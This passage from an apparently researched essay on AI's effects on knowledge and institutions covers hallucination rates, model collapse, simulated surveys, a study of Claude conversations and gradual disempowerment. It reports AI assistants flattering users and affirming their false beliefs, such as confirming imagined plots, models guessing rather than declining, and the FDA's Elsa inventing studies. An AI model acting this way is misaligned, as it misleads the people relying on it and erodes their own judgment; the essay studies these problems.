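The rate therefore excludes questions the model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining to answer. In October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

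A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so simple arithmetic gives a fuller picture for four of the models:

| Model | Correct, out of 100 questions | Wrong, out of 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Chance that a definite answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
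| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | about 57% | 13% |

The last column, which leaves out partly right answers, matters most to someone who can't check the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its definite answers are about three times as likely to be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but is still safer, because it answers so many more questions correctly that it has fewer left to guess at.

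The test uses hard questions and measures what a model knows without looking anything up, so errors should be rarer in everyday use. The firm's figures also suggest that frequent guessing is not inherent to the technology. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. Companies could evidently build models that guess much less, though such models may also answer fewer questions, which customers may not like.

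#### Whether a reliable answer is enough

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that even if AI's errors nearly disappeared, people who settled for its answers would lose their understanding of why things are true. Hila distinguishes beliefs that rest on reasons a person can give from beliefs that merely come from a reliable source, which AI can supply in bulk. People need the understanding that comes with the first kind to do their jobs and act as citizens.

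People have always relied on sources they couldn't evaluate in detail. The officer trusts her doctor's advice about her blood pressure without knowing the trials behind it. Hila accepts this as long as people keep assessing whether the source is reliable. Hila also holds that language models only pass on information that somebody has already justified, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that claim out of date. The condition about assessing sources still holds. If everybody relies on the same few assistants, somebody has to keep testing them against something else.

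Links alone won't do that, since few readers follow them and even a good source may not support the claim it is cited for. Assistants could help by showing the sentence that supports each claim, so that readers could check it in seconds. Regular outside audits of large samples of answers, like the one Xu and colleagues did, would help more, because most readers would then not have to check anything. A newspaper that misreports a study can print a correction for all its readers, but a mistake in a private chat reaches one person and nobody else knows to correct it. All of this assumes that the sources continue to exist. Farrell and Shalizi may be right that a model's answer puts readers in contact with human authors, but those authors have to be able to afford to write, and at least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry display advertising, which earns their publishers nothing when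 nobody visits.

### Generated data in place of observation

The officer's imaginary residents are a different problem because she has no original answers to look up. A model produced the data from patterns in older data. If another model learns from that output, and a third learns from the second, small losses of variety and accuracy accumulate. Researchers call this model collapse.

#### A worked case

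Suppose a very simple model represents only the heights of adults in a country. The true heights follow a bell curve centred on 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and so a variance of 100. In each round, the current model generates 100 heights, and a new model fits a bell curve to those heights alone. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable. The centre of that curve is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance from that centre.

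The variance comes out slightly too small. The centre of a sample is, by construction, as close as possible to the points in that sample, so distances from it are on average a little shorter than distances from the true centre. For a sample of n heights:

expected new variance = (n − 1)/n × old variance

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm instead of 10 cm. If the mean stays the same, the share of people taller than 190 cm falls from 2.3% to about 1 in 2,000.

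The centre also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the previous centre and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 rounds, it has typically moved about 8 cm. The final model therefore describes a country where everyone is about the same height, and its average height is probably wrong.

The typical run keeps only about 13% of the variance, because the 37% average is pulled up by a few runs in which the variance happened to grow. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance removes the 1% shrinkage on average, but the typical run still ends with only about 36%. Variance is still lost because 100 heights never contain everything about the curve they came from, and later samples cannot recover what one sample misses.

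#### What has happened with real models

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth version, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare events disappear first, as the people over 190 cm did in the example.

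In the same paper, keeping a random tenth of the original data in each round left only a minor decline. Similarly, if 10 of the 100 heights in each round of the height model are fresh measurements of real people, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of falling towards zero. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added generated data to it in each round. Errors then stayed within a fixed limit, both in their mathematics and in experiments with text, images and molecules. In the height model, the same approach keeps the expected variance above about 98% of the original.

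By 2025 researchers were debating how realistic the original set-up was. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight different definitions of model collapse in the research and argued that the most alarming predictions assumed conditions nobody would choose, such as throwing away all the real data each time a new model is trained. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, gives more reason for concern, showing that under some conditions even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

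The leading models had not collapsed by December 2026. They improved quickly while AI-written text spread across the web, and companies now deliberately train them on generated data. This works in mathematics and programming because a checker throws out wrong answers, which gives the model an outside source of correction that the height model lacked. But better scores on checkable tasks don't show that models have kept everything else. A model could get much better at algebra and still lose a regional dialect or a minority opinion, and few tests would detect the loss.

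#### Surveys without respondents

The temptation to replace observation is more immediate in opinion research. For almost nothing, a researcher can ask a model to answer as a 62-year-old widow from a small town, without having to find such a woman and persuade her to talk.

James Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play people from a long-running American election survey and rate their feelings towards various political and social groups. The average ratings came close to the real ones, but the simulated people varied less, and the relationships between their characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Of the many relationships the researchers estimated, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and real data, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. A council using this method might have estimated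 the average opinion of the pool fairly well but reached the opposite of the correct conclusion about who would suffer from its closure.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) did much better in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by first interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. When the model had only demographic details such as age and sex, the figure was about 71%. The improvement came from more than 2,000 hours of interviews, so the method is a useful way to extend observation but still depends on it.

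Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones probably imitate people better. But their training data still doesn't cover anything that happened after they were trained. If the pool's boiler failed in January and half the regular swimmers joined a gym, a model's answers won't reflect that unless someone supplies the information.

A large simulated sample also gives a false impression of precision. A random sample of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points because each resident adds evidence about the town. Simulated residents all come from one model, so generating 100,000 of them would give the officer a very exact estimate of the model's output without adding information about the town.

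#### Why a second model is a poor second opinion

Comparing answers from several models is a weaker precaution than comparing answers from several people, because models from different companies resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Across a wider set of open-ended questions, different models' answers had an average similarity of 71% to 82% on the researchers' scale.

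Models share mistakes as well as harmless clichés about time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Some of this overlap comes from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, which people also tend to choose. Still, agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, especially among the most accurate ones, which are the least likely to catch one another's mistakes.

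Fresh measurement keeps generated data accurate, and the height example suggests that even a small amount can help a lot. The officer could use a model to draft the questionnaire and find confusing questions, then survey 200 actual residents. If she also ran the simulation, she could compare the two sets of results and decide whether to give the simulated one any weight. Statistical agencies could do the same on a larger scale by continuing to run a smaller real survey alongside any simulated one. The danger is that the real survey will look like a waste of money as long as it agrees with the model, and a finance committee will cut it shortly before the two would have differed.

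### Conversation with AI in place of other people's judgment

The officer has no source to consult about her dispute with her colleague, and a survey won't settle whether her draft is fair. People usually talk such questions over with someone, who may tell them they are being unreasonable. An AI assistant can take over that role, and until recently there was very little evidence about what happens when it does.

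The largest study so far is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, judgments that were not really their own or actions that didn't fit their values. They call these risks:

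- Reality distortion potential, as when the assistant confirms somebody's belief that the government is following them.
- Value judgment distortion potential, as when somebody repeatedly asks the assistant to decide who is right or whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, as when somebody has the assistant write every message to a partner and sends the messages unchanged.

For privacy reasons, no researcher read the conversations. A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe, and summarized groups of similar conversations.

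Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for some 40% of all use. The low overall rate therefore partly reflects how many people use Claude to write code. Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

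The assistant rarely invented things outright. Most often it agreed too readily with what somebody already believed, and the person came back with a bigger claim. Many of these conversations grew more extreme, with the assistant using words like "CONFIRMED" while people described elaborate plots against them. The most common subject was what another person was thinking. An assistant is especially poorly placed to judge that because it has heard only one side of the story and, unlike a mutual friend, has never met the other person.

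#### Why the risk is not a measure of harm

These figures count conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs or choices, not people who were harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. A doctor could abuse that control, but most don't. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her brother may send exactly what she would have wanted to say. Researchers can't tell from the transcript whether she did, because it doesn't contain her values.

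The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as users expressing regret or saying they had acted on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those still believed what the assistant had confirmed. Others had sent messages the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it. The researchers found no such signs for value judgments. The true numbers could be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the assistant about it.

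The true rates could also be lower, because the ratings come from a model. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion cases. Sharma and colleagues say that the method does not give precise rates. The study also has no comparison group, so it does not show AI's effect. Without AI, some of those who believed in a plot would have found an online forum that agreed with them, and others would have talked to a relative who disagreed.

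#### The rise over time and the higher ratings

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also grew within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics doesn't explain all of the rise. Anthropic released new models around June, but the increase took months, and people may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. Another possible explanation is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave a thumbs down about broken code, and personal conversations become a larger share of the rated ones.

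The ratings are more worrying than the trend. People gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general. This was true of all three types, even when someone appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval dropped well below normal only when there were signs, often including regret, that an actual judgment or action had gone against the person's values. So people notice when the assistant has led them to do something they dislike, but not when it has led them to believe something false, as one would expect if the belief feels true.

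AI companies train their models on people's preferences, which could teach assistants to flatter. Researchers tested one such system on 360 prompts they had designed to invite bad responses, and it neither encouraged nor discouraged those responses much. That is better than training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a company that relied on the system would not fix the problem.

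A company could train its assistant to ask what the other person would say, or to tell users when it has heard only one side. That would be an improvement, with little drawback beyond some lost approval from users. But even a very frank assistant knows only what the user tells it about the situation. It has seen the officer's draft but not who comes to the pool on a Tuesday morning, as her colleague has. In the study, about a quarter of the people who leaned heavily on Claude seemed to have nobody else to turn to, and most of the others had some support, with gaps. These people lack someone who knows the same people and places and can object without being asked.

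## Whether courts, universities and the press can survive AI doing their work

Courts, universities and newspapers let people object and get an answer. A losing party can appeal, a reviewer can reject a paper and a reader can demand a correction. AI would therefore not replace these institutions just by writing their judgments, lectures and articles.

### What a judgment does besides settling a case

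Suppose a landlord sues a former tenant for £1,200 over a ruined kitchen floor. The judge hears them both, finds that a leak in the landlord's pipe caused most of the damage, and orders the tenant to pay £200. She explains why in three pages. Now suppose an AI system reads the case papers and produces the same explanation, word for word.

The judge is answerable for her version. If she turns out to be a friend of the tenant, a higher court can set the decision aside and she can lose her post. Nobody can discipline the AI system. The landlord could complain about the company that sold it or the ministry that bought it, but neither considered his case.

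The landlord can also challenge the judge's reasons. If he thinks she ignored the plumber's report, the appeal judges will read her three pages to see how she dealt with it. This check works best if her written reasons are the ones that led to her decision. Judges sometimes decide first and find reasons later, but a judge who can't justify a result on paper may change her mind. A language model can write a fluent justification for either result on request, so the reasons it gives are weak evidence of why it chose one.

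The case may even change the rules. If a higher court agrees with the judge about leaking pipes, later courts will follow its decision until somebody persuades them it was wrong or parliament changes the law. An AI could help make that argument, but if it also decided every case, people would have far fewer chances to persuade a court that an earlier decision was wrong.

A judge doesn't have to write a judgment herself. In some courts, clerks draft judgments that judges then correct and sign. An AI draft could work the same way, provided the judge still made up her own mind. But a judge with 40 cases in a week may sign whatever draft she is given, and an outsider reading the judgment couldn't tell whether she had decided the case herself.

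### The argument that AI destroys institutions

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) is the most sweeping statement of the danger. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that using AI as designed wears institutions down, whatever its makers intend. They posted the paper in December 2025, and the abstract of their June 2026 revision still calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

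They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education. Hospitals and schools are organisations, which put those norms and values into practice. By this definition, a university could keep its buildings, fees and name after the norms and values of higher education had disappeared from it. Healthy institutions have a purpose, a hierarchy of roles, expertise and some independence, and they can adapt. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded.

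Hartzog and Silbey then borrow the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that prompts people to use it in a particular way, as a mug prompts them to lift it and drink. They blame three affordances of AI.

Hartzog and Silbey think AI encourages people to hand over skilled work. In their view, this harms expertise even when the AI is right, because staff get less practice and experienced employees stop passing on what they know. When the AI is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake. Some evidence supports their argument. They cite a survey in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI, and the Polish colonoscopy study also suggests that skills can fade. They also claim that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas, but its mathematical discoveries in 2026 have made that claim hard to defend.

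AI also makes it tempting for organisations to skip the points at which people would stop and argue. When an insurer's software rejects a claim, the patient may learn only that her costs have risen. The software's designers have in effect decided whom to cover, and she can't contest their rule because she can't see it. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI has no reason to defy its superiors, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did when he judged a missile warning to be false and did not pass it on. These claims rest mostly on argument rather than evidence. An insurer can also hide a rule in a staff manual, and a law could make it disclose the rule in either case. Petrov's case shows that a person may resist, but a single case can't show how often people do.

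The last affordance is isolation. People who consult an agreeable machine deal less with colleagues who disagree with them and lose practice at settling differences. The evidence for this is thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. It found that 54% of recipients came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. Careless work done without AI might have lowered their opinion of the sender just as much.

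#### The damage to each institution

Hartzog and Silbey's argument about the rule of law relies mainly on two imagined cases. In one, the American tax authority demands $100,000 because its AI found the debt, but the agency can't explain how. In the other, a judge passes an unusually long sentence because her software calculated the best length. Both would be intolerable because nobody could contest the decision or predict the next one, but a secret formula on paper would be intolerable for the same reason. Their footnotes include a more persuasive, real case, in which an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 Dutch parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. But officials and courts also failed those parents, because they should have provided that recourse.

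In higher education, they expect AI to weaken learning, make ideas more alike, push research towards questions that can be answered with numbers, and destroy trust in teachers. The experiments on learning partly support the first claim, and the study of 41 million scientific papers slightly supports the second. They offer almost no evidence for the shift towards numbers, and the footnote to that passage in their draft cites an article about proposed cuts to American science budgets. On trust, they cite a survey in which half of school students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. The survey only records a feeling, but it is relevant because students who feel that way may also stop asking questions.

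Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI can produce false or empty articles with almost no effort, while refuting them takes as much work as ever. They also argue that good reporting takes courage, which AI doesn't have, and that some of the richest people in the world own the AI. The point about effort is sound, though they accept that the internet had already caused much of the problem. They also predict that models will degenerate as they train on their own output, but this has not happened to the leading models. The loss of readers to AI summaries is a better-documented threat to newspapers.

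In discussing civic life, Hartzog and Silbey draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who documented how Americans withdrew from clubs, committees and local meetings in the last third of the twentieth century. People who meet regularly learn to do favours without expecting an immediate return, and Hartzog and Silbey fear that time spent with chatbots will replace those meetings. The decline Putnam measured began in the 1960s, so it can't be evidence about AI, but it suggests that a society can lose such habits over decades without anyone deciding to give them up.

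#### Whether the harm is built in

A critic can accept most of these risks and still reject the claim that AI will destroy these institutions, because nearly all the risks depend on how an institution uses AI. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) proposes three conditions for using AI in government. Identifiable people must remain accountable, staff must be able to verify that the system works, and agencies must not use AI where it would weaken their legitimacy or their care for the public.

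Hartzog and Silbey discuss this proposal and reply that organisations short of time and money will not keep to such conditions. The judge with 40 cases shows why that is plausible. But the prediction depends on tight budgets and human weakness, so it could be wrong in a well-funded court. Their remedies are also milder than their diagnosis. They want outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with local action and reforms to reduce inequality. In a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) also discuss the case for AI tools made for a particular institution. If such tools can be safe, the harm is not inherent in AI.

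### Institutions that already fail people

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School in Boston, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he questions their basis for comparison. They seem to compare AI with courts that always give reasons, universities that inquire freely and newspapers that hold the powerful to account. Perlman calls these noble aspirations but says the institutions don't operate that way in practice. Hartzog and Silbey do admit that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but Perlman wants them to examine how serious those failings are and where AI might reduce them.

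His objection is strongest for people who get little from the courts now. By some estimates, nearly 30% of legal needs in the United States go unmet, despite decades of effort to supply free lawyers. The tenant with the ruined floor may be one of these people. In a passage that the law professor Paul Horwitz quotes in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Perlman points out that comparing imperfect AI help with no help is different from comparing it with a competent lawyer's help. An assistant that told the tenant to photograph the pipe and ask for the plumber's report could save him £1,000, even if it got some of the law wrong.

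The evidence that AI delivers this benefit is still weak. A working paper by Shah and Levy examines people who bring cases in American federal courts without a lawyer. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* says the paper hints that AI may be helping these people get to court, and perhaps win, but adds that Shah and Levy do not conclude this. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI may not make legal outcomes cheaper by itself, because professional rules limit who may give legal help, people still have to oversee the process, and the value of legal work often depends on what the other side can do. For example, a landlord who also has AI can answer a tenant's better defence with a longer claim.

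Perlman's point also shows that different uses of AI in the courts should be judged separately. An AI that helps the tenant argue gives the judge more reasons to consider, whereas one that decides the case leaves him without a person to argue to. But the first use could lead to the second. If cheap drafting brings in five times as many claims, an overloaded court will be tempted to let AI decide some of them.

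Horwitz notes that law school deans have reasons to favour AI, since donors and competitors expect it. He also reports that Perlman disclosed using Claude to draft much of the response, but said he had thought of nearly all the points himself. The response is therefore a small example of AI writing that a person answers for, since readers can hold Perlman to every sentence, including those Claude drafted.

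Horwitz sees Perlman as weighing costs against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as urging precaution against an irreversible catastrophe. Precaution makes more sense when a loss is hard to reverse. A court can cancel a software contract next year, but a profession that stops training beginners may need a generation to recover. Horwitz doubts that AI started the institutions' troubles, and compares it to an accelerant poured on a house that was already burning. His example is the 2020 revolt by *New York Times* staff against the paper's opinion editor, which happened before chatbots were common. He blames the publisher for giving in. Others could see the revolt as a sign of a healthy institution, since the staff were challenging a decision they thought wrong.

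### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and Shalizi also distrust claims that AI will do away with institutions, but for a different reason. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat language models, markets and bureaucracies as ways of simplifying a world too complicated for anyone to grasp. A price reduces everything that affects the supply of tin to one number, and a census form reduces a family to a few ticked boxes. A language model reduces a huge amount of text to a statistical summary that people can question in ordinary language, so it is also a little like a library.

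Every simplification leaves something out, and some people gain from the omission. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to lift the whole batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical and neutral. People who lose out when AI sorts their applications may find it even harder to explain, since the patterns the model uses may have no name in ordinary language.

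Farrell and Shalizi don't expect a bureaucracy without people, partly because a bureaucracy's goals conflict. A benefits office has to be quick, cheap, fair and hard to defraud, and improving one of these often makes another worse. Drawing on the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, they argue that officials can only look for a compromise that is good enough. AI doesn't supply an objective way to weigh speed against fairness, so the balance between them remains a political dispute.

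They are right about the quarrel, but the office could still lose its staff. A minister could settle the balance alone and have software apply it to every case. Farrell discusses something close to this in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was Elon Musk's project to cut back the American federal administration. Farrell argues that it was based on the assumption that officials should answer mainly to the people at the top, which made AI attractive as a way around officials who resisted. Other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. Governments have also had to keep people's cooperation partly because officials can refuse or delay, and Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on this need for cooperation.

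A ruler who replaced such officials with AI might regret it. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests, so the central government took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. AI trained to repeat the official line could similarly hide bad news. Its answers can also change with the wording of a question, so an official with an agenda could learn which wording gets the answer he wants.

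#### Whether AI agents are a category error

Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The argument comes from an earlier *Science* paper by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They say an intelligent agent perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and devises new goals, whereas large models only summarise and rearrange what people have produced. They argue that people mistake these models for agents because we're used to thinking in characters, and chatbots are successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. They expected that making the models larger wouldn't turn them into agents, but accepted that some other kind of AI might someday become one.

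The claim that large models are no more like agents than a library catalogue is hard to reconcile with the AI agents of late 2026. When Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code, they had to do more than rearrange text. Such a program uses a large model to write a step, runs the checker, reads the error and tries something else, all within a narrow digital setting. The argument holds up best on goals. People chose the theorem, so the objection that these systems are not "self-motivated" still has some force.

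The answer matters less for institutions than the dispute suggests, because a system can take over an official's decisions without wanting anything. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels a woman's housing benefit. Its output may connect her to millions of authors, but she can't appeal to any of them. She needs to know which official or company deployed the agent, and comparing AI to a library doesn't help her find out.

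*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) proposes that researchers study language models as "a new kind of social actor", without assuming that they have consciousness or moral agency. It defines a social actor as anything whose behaviour influences others in a social system, which is broad enough to include a traffic light. But its practical suggestion to study the combined effects of AI decisions is a good one. An agent's decision about a single benefit claim may look reasonable even if millions of such decisions can change who applies and what later systems learn from. Researchers would have to follow whole populations for years to see these effects, and most research so far looks at how individuals respond to AI.

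### A minister in Albania and an assistant at the FDA

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot called Diella a minister and gave it the job of fighting corruption in public procurement. The state's information-technology agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). Choosing who wins government contracts is a valuable power, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella gained less legal authority than its title implied.

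Diella's first year went badly. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, relaying findings from a network of investigative journalists, reports that the inquiry also concerns alleged cooperation with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Rama defended the project at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that it was meant to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

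The allegations may prove false, and they concern the agency rather than any decision by Diella. But they expose a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine, because the people who write its criteria, choose its data and maintain it can still take bribes. Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with a similar point, that AI may replace human judgment less than it moves it from the person handling a case to the people who design the system. A corrupt designer could rig every tender, which a corrupt official would have to do one at a time. Investigators still have to look for people to hold responsible, because punishing Diella would achieve nothing. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Giving the software a ministerial title makes that harder to see.

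The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, gave AI a more limited role when it introduced an assistant called Elsa in 2025. Hartzog and Silbey describe this as handing over parts of the approval process, but the FDA kept the authority to approve drugs, and its officials answer to Congress and the courts. Employees told reporters that Elsa made up studies and misrepresented real ones. Hartzog and Silbey don't identify any drug that the agency wrongly approved as a result.

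The employees could report the invented studies because they knew enough to recognise them, which supports Hartzog and Silbey's concern about expertise. Elsa may also be a better guide than Diella to how AI will enter public institutions. Making software a minister attracts international press, but an AI office assistant can shape what officials read before they decide, and outsiders may hear about it only if staff complain. The State Bar of California, for example, disclosed in April 2025 that it had used AI to write questions for its bar exam.

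## How economies, states and cultures could stop depending on people

The FDA's employees could expose the studies that Elsa made up because the agency still needed them to read drug companies' evidence. Governments and companies need people's work, and that need gives people influence that doesn't come from laws or votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose this influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover.

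They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
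4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several go wrong together, people could end up disempowered, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The central idea is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. A mine owner who cares nothing for the miners still has to pay them enough, and keep the mine safe enough, that they come to work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They accept that human societies have done appalling things, but even the worst regimes needed people to run them and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

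### What ties the economy to people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output. About 60% of output pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer buying a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to earn a living, even if none of them cares about her, and she can pay for it mainly because she does something useful for somebody else.

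AI could break this chain by lowering her wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and the people who had done them moved into other work. AI that can do nearly all mental work might take the new jobs as well. People who earn less also buy less, so businesses have less reason to make what those people want. Strikes put little pressure on an employer who can carry on without the strikers, and people with little to spend can't achieve much by boycotting.

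Firms would have strong reasons to replace employees with AI. An AI system can work all night, and a company can copy it, which it can't do with an experienced employee. Employers also pay taxes on staff and follow safety rules for them, while few such taxes or rules apply to software. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision might lose its customers to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for work they think AI will take, so human skills could disappear before AI can replace them.

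The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. They might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while most resources go into running AI for purposes they didn't choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Food and housing could then become unaffordable even if entertainment were nearly free.

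Absolute disempowerment requires much more to go wrong. AI would have to replace most workers, and governments would have to fail to share the proceeds. Even then, any people who still owned and controlled the businesses doing the outbidding would not have lost power, however badly everyone else was doing.

### What ties the state to people

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their people. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

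Taxes show how AI could change this. Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%, and AI then triples its output while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages before tax | 60 | 15 |
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax that workers pay | 18 | 4.5 |
| Share of revenue lost if only labour tax stops | 60% | 5% |

If a general strike removed only the tax on labour, the government would lose 60% of its revenue before the change and 5% after it. The real difference would be larger, because a strike before the change would also stop factories and wipe out much of the tax on profits, whereas afterwards the machines would keep running.

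The workers need not be poorer. Their take-home pay falls from 42 to 10.5, but the government collects 60 more than before, so it could spend 31.5 to restore their incomes in full and have 28.5 left over. They would live as well as before, but three-quarters of their income would come from a government that hardly needs their taxes. This would be relative disempowerment, and it would not show up in a survey of living standards.

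A state's need for soldiers and police may matter more than its need for taxpayers. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs people willing to do it, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Replacing the soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove that risk, and AI surveillance could help the ruler stop the protest before it started.

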